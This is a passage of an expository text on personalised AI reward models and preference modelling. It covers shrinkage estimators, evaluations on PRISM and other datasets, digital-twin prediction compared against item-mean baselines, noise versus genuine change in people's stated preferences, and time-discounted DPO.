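Personalised reward models usually handle a new user as Russell suggests: they start with the population's average weights and let the person's own data pull the estimate away from them. Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation:

w_user = w_population + δ_user

Training penalises large deviations, so δ stays near zero until the user's choices justify moving it. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does the same for image generators. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts existing users into several types and uses these types, instead of one overall average, to help predict the preferences of users who have given little feedback.

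Statisticians have a formula for how far to move. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to people who rate chatbot answers:

estimate = ω × (the person's own average) + (1 − ω) × (the population average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much people really differ from one another, and V measures how uncertain the person's own average is. A meal-planning assistant might use the formula to learn how spicy a new user likes food, on a scale from 0 to 100. The population average is 40, people differ from it with a standard deviation of 10, and the error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20. The new user's ratings average 70 throughout. After one rating, V is 400, ω is 100/500 = 0.2, and the estimate is 46. After four ratings, V falls to 100, ω rises to 0.5, and the estimate is 55. After sixteen, ω is 0.8 and the estimate is 64.

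This formula doesn't use the dates of the ratings either. If the user develops a stomach ulcer after the sixteenth rating and rates the next four dishes 30 each, the estimate only drops to about 58.

Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers in 2023. The test was to predict the ratings, from 0 to 100, that each of 1,394 participants gave to answers held back from the fitting. Using the same conversion from reward score to rating for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately cut the error to 23.7, and blending each person's fit with the average cut it to 23.3, which is 8.58 percent lower than with the shared conversion. Demographics could not have replaced the individual fits. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a detectable effect, and it accounted for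 less than 2 percent of the variation in people's baseline ratings.

Raj's method predicts people's marks better, but it doesn't help an assistant decide what to write. It stretches or shifts each person's scale, which almost never changes which of two answers scores higher. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34 percent both before and after the adjustment. Most of the gain in predicting marks remained even when Raj scrambled the reward scores, so the method mainly learned that some people give higher marks than others.

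### What personal weights add for real people

Many papers on personalised reward models test them on invented users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) relies on three widely used benchmarks. Two construct users who care about different qualities of an answer, and the third simulates users by mixing existing reward models in different proportions. A method that models people as weighted mixtures will naturally do well on users built that way.

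Real users have been harder to predict. LoRe's published code reached about 98 percent accuracy on choices held back from training. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

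They then tried their own method on 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices from five countries. It predicted about 67 percent of held-back choices correctly, against 64 percent for the unmodified reward model. But setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the improvement came from the shared part. Even users with more than 250 recorded choices gained nothing from personal weights. For 60 new users, learning personal weights from five choices made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than treating each user as average, and learning from up to 50 choices never beat treating them as average.

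A null result like this could mean the method is too weak to find personal tastes. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite tastes in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. So the method would probably have found strong, simple disagreements if the data contained them. It could still have missed weaker ones, or ones the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

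The best test so far asked people to judge models that researchers had personalised for them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had given their ratings. Each participant talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model trained by DPO on everyone's PRISM choices together
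- a version trained by DPO with a personal code for each participant, which combined shared components using personal weights
- a model whose instructions described the participant's demographics, in some cases with a summary of their preferences

When participants saw one answer from each model, they picked the personally trained model 31.8 percent of the time, the one trained on pooled data 28.5 percent, the ordinary one 22.0 percent and the one with a written description 17.7 percent. After longer conversations, they rated the personally trained model 5.8 points out of 100 above the ordinary model, and the pooled one 4.3 points above it. Personal data thus added about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled data. This small advantage is the strongest result in favor of personal weights that comes from the people being modeled.

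Part of the benefit of training had little to do with taste. The two trained models wrote longer answers and were more sycophantic. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the personally trained model still had a significant advantage over the ordinary one.

People may differ more than these results suggest. PRISM's original answers were under 50 words, which leaves little room for differences in style, and each participant supplied only a few conversations. A pooled model may also pick up some of a person's taste from the questions they ask. Still, the previous section's case for individual models rested on people disagreeing strongly, and developers can't yet predict much of that disagreement from the data they have collected.

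### Interview agents and digital twins

A language model can imitate a person by reading about them, without weights trained for that person. The computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this for 1,052 Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). The participants were representative of the population in age, gender, race, region, education and political ideology, according to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*. An AI interviewed each of them for two hours. The researchers then put each transcript, about 6,500 words long, in a language model's prompt and had the model answer, as that person, questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

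People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes the resulting measure, normalised accuracy, as the share of a person's answers that the agent got right divided by the share that the person repeated. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and the agent matches 68 of the original answers, normalised accuracy is 68/80 = 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that the agent matched people's original answers as often as they did themselves two weeks later.

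Agents given a person's interview scored 0.83, and adding survey answers raised this to 0.86. Agents given only a person's demographics scored 0.74, about nine tenths of the interview agents' score. Normalised accuracy was 0.80 for personality questionnaires and 0.66 for economic games, in which participants make decisions about money. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said that a two-hour interview doesn't come close to capturing a whole person, though it seems to be enough to get a sense of someone's attitudes.

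A second large project, Twin-2K-500, used a questionnaire instead of an interview. Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four rounds, covering personality, reasoning, spending and economic preferences, and repeated some of them in the last round. Digital twins given participants' answers from the earlier rounds predicted the repeated answers with about 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent of the participants' consistency with their own earlier answers.

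### How much of the accuracy is the average answer

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's self-consistency corrects for noise in their answers, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned anything about the individual. If 85 percent of people say they lock their door at night, a model that predicts "yes" for everybody will be right 85 percent of the time. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested how much of the reported accuracy comes from this kind of guessing in *Item-Mean Surrogates*.

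One analysis split each answer into the item mean, which is the average of all respondents' answers to that question, and the person's deviation from it. If the average interest in camping is 60 out of 100 and Carla answers 30, her deviation is −30. The analysis then compared published language-model predictions with a baseline that used no information about the person and always predicted the average of other people's answers. It also measured how much of the variation in deviations the models explained, using the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations.

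| Data | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation between people that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies with Twin-2K-500's pool of participants | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social-science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Predicting the average answer for everyone did best in all four comparisons. In Twin-2K-500, its accuracy was 92.6 percent of the participants' own consistency, compared with 89.0 percent for the digital twins. A model of individuals can therefore score close to human consistency and still be less accurate than a model that treats everyone alike.

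Noise in people's deviations only partly accounts for the low figures in the last column. Twin-2K-500 asked some questions twice, usually about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers to measure the noise. They found that 61.2 percent of the variation was stable, meaning that it showed up both times, and 38.8 percent was noise. The twins explained 5.3 percent of the total variation, while the most any model could explain was the stable 61.2 percent.

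The stable part has two components. Some people answer higher than others on nearly every question, and this general tendency made up 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The other 54.8 points were specific to the question. If Carla answers 5 points above average on most questions, her 30 on camping combines a general tendency of +5 with a specific dislike of −35, and an assistant planning her holiday needs to know about the dislike.

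The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the question-specific part, falling short of 100 percent because a single earlier answer also contains noise. Raj's result is consistent with this, since the improvement there was mostly in estimating how high each person tends to rate things.

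More information about a person improved predictions a little. In the 18 new studies, a model given an empty profile explained 0.1 percent of the variation between people. Demographics raised this to 2.2 percent, and the full record of earlier surveys raised it to 4.4 percent. The gains depended on matching predictions to the right person. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each person's predictions to somebody else, the figure fell below 0.04 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. The comparison did not include the leading models of late 2026, which might do better, though these results don't suggest that a stronger model is enough.

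Fine-tuning on human answers made the model worse at predicting individual differences. After a version of GPT-4.1 was trained on participants' earlier answers, the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7 in the new studies and from 5.7 to 0.5 in Twin-2K-500. Training did make the spread of predicted answers in the new studies more realistic, raising it from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. The model had learned that people's answers vary, but not which person gives which answer. A model trained on 170 experiments showed a similar failure, explaining 7.6 percent of the variation in those experiments and 0.7 percent in new ones.

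### Where digital twins do better

Ahn and colleagues didn't rerun Park's agents, and those agents probably contain more information about individuals than the average twin in the table. With GPT-4o, the correlation between predicted and actual answers to General Social Survey questions was 0.67 on government spending to improve conditions for Black Americans and 0.72 on whether people had moved since they were 16, but only 0.17 on spending for space exploration. Presumably, interviewees talk about where they grew up and reveal their politics, but few mention space exploration.

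The same pattern appears in Twin-2K-500. The twins recovered 13.4 points of question-specific variation on ten questions about support for particular policies, but only 0.4 points on the 29 other questions, even though people's stable differences were about as large in both groups. A twin seems to predict answers well when the person's record contains something closely related to the question.

This may also explain the most favourable result of 2026. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has more than 900 answers per person from one year. They tested the twins on 183 survey questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, compared with 0.197 in an earlier evaluation of Twin-2K-500's twins on new studies. A panel that asks at length about work, family and household will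 often contain a question similar to any that the researchers hold back. Twins also improved when the model read people's raw answers instead of a written summary.

Other tests are less encouraging. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) tested how well three language models could predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 people from six demographic facts. An ordinary statistical model given the same facts agreed better with people's real answers in four of six comparisons, and the other two were inconclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent would disagree that vaccines are safe,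 and GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would. The true figure was 4 percent.

Social-media posts were no better as a source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models fill in a personality questionnaire after reading a person's Facebook posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and for people with extreme traits the models often stayed near the middle of the scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) offers a general explanation: models' answers match what one would expect from a profile much more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. A model of a retired farmer who loves techno, for example, is likely to miss that preference.

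Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant facts in a long record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested predictions of yes-or-no decisions to buy products at given prices. A small model that read the whole survey record predicted 57 percent of decisions correctly in one round and 56 percent in the other. When it read only the answers to seven questions about thrift and brand tastes, with rules for using them, it predicted 62 and 63 percent correctly. People repeated their own decisions 85 percent of the time. The results suggest that seven well-chosen answers can be more useful than 500, though the test covered only 30 people and 20 products.

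Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people when testing personalisation. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant. Its overall ranking of the four chatbots was similar to people's, but it picked a given participant's favourite only 40 percent of the time, even after reading that person's actual conversations. Guessing would give 25 percent, and the participants' own ratings matched their favourite 69 percent of the time.

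### Testing against the average and asking the person

Anyone who builds an individual model should first compare it with the item mean, the average of other people's answers to each question. The developer uses that average as the prediction for the person and scores it the same way as the model. A model that predicts less accurately than this baseline may still be useful for estimating averages, but developers shouldn't use it to make decisions for individuals. Of 52 papers that applied individual models, Ahn and colleagues found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline.

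For a question that matters, asking the person is usually better than predicting their answer. One earlier answer to the same question recovered nearly six times as much of the stable, question-specific variation as a twin with hundreds of answers to other questions. No earlier answer exists for questions nobody has asked yet, and Russell's proposal depends heavily on those, since a machine that acts for someone will keep meeting new situations. For these, a developer can ask a sample of users and use their answers to predict everyone else's. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple regression on other participants' answers to the same question. It explained 15.4 percent of the variation in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3 percent for the language model using the same records. The comparison is uneven because the regression had more information, but a developer can often get that information cheaply.

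Asking people directly also raises fewer objections. On average, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from ratings and stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits. They found chat history useful but felt that using it took control away from them. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) recommends limiting profiles to what people consented to and what the research needs, and restricting access before any data go to an outside company's model. Consent is harder to define for a twin than for a survey, because someone who agreed to answer a set of questions has not obviously agreed to let a machine answer further ones for them. A short list of direct answers avoids much of this difficulty, and the person can read and correct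 it.

People's answers need to be updated, though how often depends on the question. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of a good AI assistant from two years earlier, 92 percent agreed that the descriptions still reflected what they wanted. Nearly half still edited the text, mostly in small ways. A person can agree with the same broad description even after many of their specific choices have changed, so a developer has to ask about those choices again to find out whether they have changed.

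## Telling a change of preference from noise

When a developer asks someone the same question twice and gets different answers, the person may have changed their mind. But they may have been tired, misread the question, or never had a firm view. Updating a preference model on every new answer will therefore add a lot of noise, but discarding surprising answers will leave the model out of date.

### How often people contradict themselves

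Keswani and colleagues designed their kidney study to measure this. They invited people to five online sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session contained 60 choices between two hypothetical patients, and six of these pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

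Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match the person's more frequent choice. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The measure slightly overstates consistency, because it can't fall below 0.5 and a few random answers will often lean one way. A person who tossed a coin for each of six answers would score about 0.66 on average.

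Hard choices produced more contradictions. In the easiest pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the hardest the features split four to four. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, found the same pattern among 52 people who answered similar questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Stability was above 99 percent for pairs where nearly everyone agreed and between 86 and 88 percent for pairs that divided people. Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause, since on one divisive pair people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it.

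Close calls are the most informative choices for fitting a model, but they are also the ones people are most likely to reverse. If one patient has waited longer than another and would also gain more years of life, choosing between them doesn't show how a person trades waiting time against years gained.

Ratings of chatbot answers contain a different kind of noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They found 44 cases and judged that in 25 there was nothing to have a preference about. One participant rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, people seemed to be forming a view on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to an answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model,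 whose neutrality could seem either balanced or evasive. Only one case looked like a real opinion that hadn't yet settled. The researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, so the proportions describe the kinds of inconsistency in PRISM and not how common it is.

### Whether the person's way of deciding has changed

Six repeated pairs are a small sample of anyone's views. Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate model to each session's 60 choices and had the models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability measures how often two sessions' models agree, after a correction for luck:

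model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the models from Monday and Friday agree on 80 percent of the comparisons, and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

Models agreed slightly less when they came from sessions further apart. The rank correlation between model stability and the time between sessions was −0.12, which is statistically significant. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement always fell as the gap grew, and 0 would mean no relation.

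Low agreement between two sessions is poor evidence by itself that a person's preferences have changed, because two models fitted to 60 choices each will differ even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who follows one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of this simulated person agreed only about 88 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for models of the same real person and 74 percent for models of two different people. Most of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore appear even if that person were perfectly consistent. Ordinary noise in people's answers could account for some or all of the remaining eight points, since the simulated person makes no mistakes, though Boerstler and colleagues take them as evidence that people change how they decide. The decline in agreement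 over time in the larger study is better evidence of change, because constant noise would lower agreement equally whatever the gap between sessions.

### Four groups and what their answers could mean

Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
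|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with a wider spread of features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features and shifted the weights among them |

People with stable answers simplified their decisions over time, and this has at least two possible explanations. Someone who by the fourth session looks mainly at years of life gained may be tired of reading eight features per patient, or may have worked out, after 200 choices, that years of life are what they care about. The choices could be exactly the same in both cases. If the person was tired, a developer should trust the early sessions, when the person was considering everything, but if they were learning their own view, the later sessions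 are the better guide.

People with unstable answers are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case the developer should show them more cases and wait. Or they may think a decision this serious deserves fresh judgment each time, in which case the developer could use their current answers and point out the contradictions. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures decided faster than the 55 whose models were stable, which suggests that some of them were paying less attention. Their shifting weights don't show that they revised their views, because the researchers' measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, even for someone answering at random.

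Instability made people harder to predict. With a Bradley-Terry neural network trained on each person's own choices, the error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With GPT-2, a language model, trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 0.05, but the error rate was higher for every group, so the smaller gap is no advantage. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this is not a strong test of pooling people's choices. Individual models did better here than in the chatbot experiments, perhaps because there were at least 180 choices per person and only eight features to weigh.

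Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person answers a hard case one way 80 percent of the time, even a perfect model will wrongly predict a fifth of their answers. Error that increases with time after training is a better sign of change. For the group that was unstable on both measures, error rose as more choices passed since training. The rise was significant in three of four tests and just short of significant in the fourth. So there was probably some real change within days, or at least a steady trend such as growing fatigue.

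Five sessions took about eight days on average, which is too short to show how moral views develop over years. The participants were laypeople choosing between imaginary patients, and a transplant surgeon facing real ones might choose more consistently. The 404 who came back at least three times and passed the attention checks were probably more careful than the thousand or so who didn't.

### False alarms among a million people

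Even modest noise can cause many false updates in a system that keeps a separate model of each person's preferences. Suppose an assistant serves a million people, and each departs from their usual answer by chance 15 percent of the time. The developer updates a person's model when two new answers in a row contradict it. If nobody's preferences have changed, the probability of this is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 per person, so the system will still mark about 22,500 people as changed.

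Now suppose 1 percent of the million, or 10,000 people, have reversed their view. Each of them gives two contradicting answers with probability 0.85 × 0.85, so the rule finds 7,225 of them. It also flags 22,275 of the 990,000 who haven't changed, so only about a quarter of the updates are correct. Requiring three contradicting answers in a row raises that share to about 65 percent, but the rule then finds only 6,141 of the people who changed, and takes longer to find them.

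The real figures would probably be worse. An assistant tracks many preferences for each person, and with 20 independent ones, 37 percent of people whose preferences hadn't changed would trigger at least one false alarm. People also differ in how noisy their answers are. If half the population never slips and the other half slips 30 percent of the time, the average is still 15 percent, but the number of false alarms on one question doubles to 45,000. If both new answers come from the same bad evening, they aren't independent, so the second adds little evidence.

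An aggregate model averages out random slips only if they are equally likely to go either way. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than more consistent ones. Suppose consistent raters average 63 and inconsistent ones 50, and the inconsistent share of the workforce rises from 20 to 60 percent between two rounds of data collection. The average score would fall from 60.4 to 55.2, and people would seem to have become more tolerant even though the company had only hired different raters.

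Dropping the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. If some of those raters actually hold more lenient views, dropping them removes an opinion along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves the resulting reward model.

### Repeats, spacing, reasons and confirmation

A developer can estimate the noise by repeating questions. Few people change their moral views within a twenty-minute session, so contradictions within a session are nearly all noise. If people contradict themselves 15 percent of the time both within a session and between January and June, their views haven't changed. If the figure for January to June is 25 percent, some of them probably have changed their minds. Each repeat takes the place of a new question, but a small set of repeats is enough to estimate how noisy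 a group's answers are.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat ratings don't reveal differences in how raters interpret a word. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting, and both will look perfectly consistent. If a company rewrites its instructions so that raters switch from one meaning to the other, the scores will shift and stay shifted, just as they would after a real change of preference. To detect this, the developer has to ask raters what they think the word means.

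Spacing out repeated questions makes each answer more independent of the last, since people forget what they said and their moods pass. The right interval depends on the kind of change the developer is looking for. Two days is long enough for someone to recover from a bad evening, but far too short to show whether a new parent's wishes have changed for good.

Asking people for their reasons can help distinguish a change of preference from noise when their choices look identical. "I no longer think past drinking should count" describes a change of view, while "I was guessing" describes noise. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people change, however long a developer records them. But people's accounts of themselves aren't fully reliable. In the kidney study, participants with stable answers tended to say they used more features than their choices suggested.

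Asking people to confirm a choice catches accidental clicks, but it doesn't reveal whether they would choose the same way next week. After each choice, Boerstler and colleagues showed participants a window that named the patient about to receive the kidney and let them go back. Participants went back less than 2 percent of the time, even on divisive pairs, where more than 10 percent of their answers differed from their usual choice. Stated certainty doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that even people who said they were 100 percent certain of false claims, for example about vaccine side effects, often gave different answers later.

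A developer would probably do better to ask the question again some weeks later without showing the person their old answer. If the new answer differs, the developer can show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by. Someone who sees their old answer first may repeat it just to seem consistent, and the developer would wrongly record the preference as stable.

### Whether adults change their minds for good

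In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Either many people changed their minds, or people with other views replaced them. Researchers need to follow the same people for years to find out which is more common.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, did this with 183 questions that the survey asked the same adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of what happens when someone's answer changes. Under active updating, the new answer becomes the person's starting point from then on. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed tendency, and their answers vary around it and return to it.

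Two answers can't distinguish these accounts, because a person who says yes and then no fits both. The third answer helps. Kiley and Vaisey predict it from the other two:

expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here α is a constant and β measures how well a person's earlier answers predict the third. The parameter of interest, φ, is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions, because both earlier answers are then equally good evidence. If people update, the more recent answer is the better predictor and φ rises towards 1.

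For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 questions showed no evidence of updating. One example is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would repeat their second answer at the third interview, because the first and second answers are equally likely to be the temporary one. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

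Their count is probably too low. The 257 also include anyone who really changed, which leaves fewer people whose answers could match by chance. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer, about 37 such people would produce a total of 147. That is still only 1.6 percent of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's own method, the figure was under 1 percent for most questions and never above 5 percent. For typical survey questions, then, averaging a person's last two answers predicts the next one about as well as using only the latest, which is a reason for caution about giving older answers much less weight.

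Some changes of view did last. People updated more on gay marriage, where leading politicians were publicly changing position at the time, and on things with outside support, such as party membership, churchgoing and owning a gun. Confidence in the executive branch of government had the highest φ, but only the group for whom the president changed between the first and second interviews showed clear evidence of lasting change. Those people were judging a different administration, not necessarily changing what they wanted from one. On a few subjects, including general political outlook and whether other people can be trusted, only those aged 30 or under showed any updating.

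A second analysis gave an even stronger result. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested each question separately in each group of respondents, using all three answers instead of only predicting the third. Of 536 tests, 71 percent favoured settled dispositions, 16 percent favoured active updating, and the rest were inconclusive. People with settled dispositions could still change their answers, but those changes tended not to last.

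Later work shows that that title overstates the case. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that panels of only a few years miss changes that follow events such as becoming a parent. It used six long-running panels and found lasting change over people's lives, though the change was small compared with the differences between people. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, add that none of these methods can distinguish a small change in many people from a large change in a few. A developer would want to know which has happened, because a small change in many people calls for adjusting every model slightly, while a large change in a few calls for finding the people whose models are badly wrong.

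Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) think the two sides disagree mainly because they asked whether people change rather than how much. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, they measured how much of the systematic variation in people's answers comes from individuals changing over time. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within individuals was common but generally small. This seems the best summary of the evidence so far, but it concerns attitudes and habits that people had mostly lived with for years. Preferences about AI assistants are newer, and people may revise them faster as they learn what the assistants can do.

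### Change through replacement

If adults seldom change their minds for good, much of the change in a society's views has to come from changes in who its members are. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and half of them support a new tram line. Each year 2 percent of the adults die or move away, and 30 percent of those leaving support the tram. The same number of young people reach adulthood, and 80 percent of them support it. The town loses 60 supporters and gains 160, so support rises from 5,000 to 5,100. That is one percentage point a year, although nobody has changed their mind:

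yearly change = 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.01

After ten years at this rate, support would be 60 percent. The rise slows as support for the tram among the people leaving gets closer to support among the people arriving, and it stops once the two are equal.

A survey of a fresh sample each year would show the rise but not its cause, and a survey that kept returning to the same people would miss it. Researchers need both kinds to tell replacement from persuasion, and the cause can differ even between issues that seem alike. American opinion shifted considerably on both gay marriage and legalising marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their views on gay marriage, while the shift on marijuana came mainly from cohort replacement. Vaisey and Kiley later found some lasting individual change on marijuana too, in at least one group of respondents.

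When a system has one model per person, the collection can go out of date through replacement even if every existing model stays accurate. In the tram example, about a fifth of the town's adults after ten years had no model at the start. If the developer re-tests only the original users, their models will keep passing, but the estimate of the town's opinion will be ten points too low. The developer has to add models for new people and stop counting the models of people who have gone.

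The average of other recent newcomers would also be a better starting point for those new models here than the average of all existing users. The newcomers' support for the tram is 80 percent and the town's average is 50 percent, so a model that starts at the town's average will be wrong about most newcomers until it has enough of their own answers. Young adults also seem to change their minds more than older people on some subjects, so it makes sense to ask them again more often. But when an issue becomes as prominent as gay marriage did, a developer should ask everyone again.

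## Updating a model as preferences drift

A model that treats preferences as fixed adapts slowly when they change, and it gets slower as its data accumulate. Suppose an assistant asks its user whether they want to check each email draft before it is sent. The user says yes to 900 of the first 1,000 questions. Then they come to trust the assistant and say yes only 10 percent of the time. After 100 more answers, 910 of all 1,100 answers, or 83 percent, are yes, so the assistant still expects a yes. That share won't fall to 50 percent until the user has given 1,000 answers under the new preference.

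The reason is visible in the formula for updating an average, with a yes counted as 1, a no as 0, and n as the number of answers so far:

new average = old average + (1/n) × (latest answer − old average)

By the thousandth answer, each new one closes only a thousandth of the gap. That makes sense if the preference is fixed, because the old average is then very accurate. If the preference can change, the developer can replace 1/n with a constant such as 0.05:

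new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (latest answer − old estimate)

This has the same effect as giving the latest answer a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, the one before that 0.95², and so on, where 0.95 is the discount factor. The estimate drops below 50 percent after 14 new answers. After 100, the first 1,000 answers have 0.6 percent of the total weight, and the estimate is about 10.5 percent.

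Discounting older answers makes the estimate noisier. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimate is only as reliable as an average of (1 + 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 39 equally weighted answers, however many the user has given. If the user had never changed and still said yes 90 percent of the time, the plain average of 1,000 answers would typically be off by about 1 percentage point and the discounted estimate by about 5. A factor of 0.99 reduces the typical error to about 2 points, but the estimate then takes 69 answers to drop below 50 percent.

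Discounting older data is worth the extra noise only if people change often enough. Heavy discounting probably suits people's habits with a new assistant better than the settled attitudes that Kiley and Vaisey studied. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can fit the model to data up to May with several discount factors and keep the factor that gives the best predictions for June.

### Discounting old choices in DPO

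Son and colleagues built a discount into DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairwise choices. They first add time to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a chosen over b at time t) = sigmoid(r(a, t) − r(b, t))

Here r(a, t) is the score of answer a at time t. Learning separate scores for every month would leave very little data for each. Their method, non-stationary DPO, learns only the scores for the present time, T, and treats older choices as weaker evidence about them. Training minimises

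the sum over all recorded choices of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and γ is the discount factor. Choices from the latest step in the data, T − 1, have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

In the earlier disclaimer example, pooling 600 old and 400 recent comparisons gave a prediction of 58 percent, although only 10 percent of people now choose the disclaimer. If those comparisons arrived at 100 a month, a γ of 0.7 per month would lower the prediction to 27 percent. That is still too high, but the model would rank the two answers correctly.

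Any guarantee about such a method needs a limit on how far preferences can move. Son and colleagues describe people's preferences at each time by a list of d numbers, θ, and assume that the total distance this list travels is at most B, the variation budget:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … ≤ B

One sudden reversal could use up the whole budget, or many small steps could. The quantity they bound is regret, which is the average reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best model for current preferences. With n recorded choices, regret is at most of the order of

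d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

Standard methods achieve a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the bound takes four times as much data in that case and sixteen times as much when preferences drift. The proof covers a simplified language model whose scores are a weighted sum of given features. It also assumes that data arrive at a roughly steady rate, so the record must be sixteen times as long, with no more total change in preferences over that longer period.

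The error has one part that comes from having too little data and another that comes from using outdated data. Lowering γ shrinks the outdated part and enlarges the other. The theorem balances them with

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

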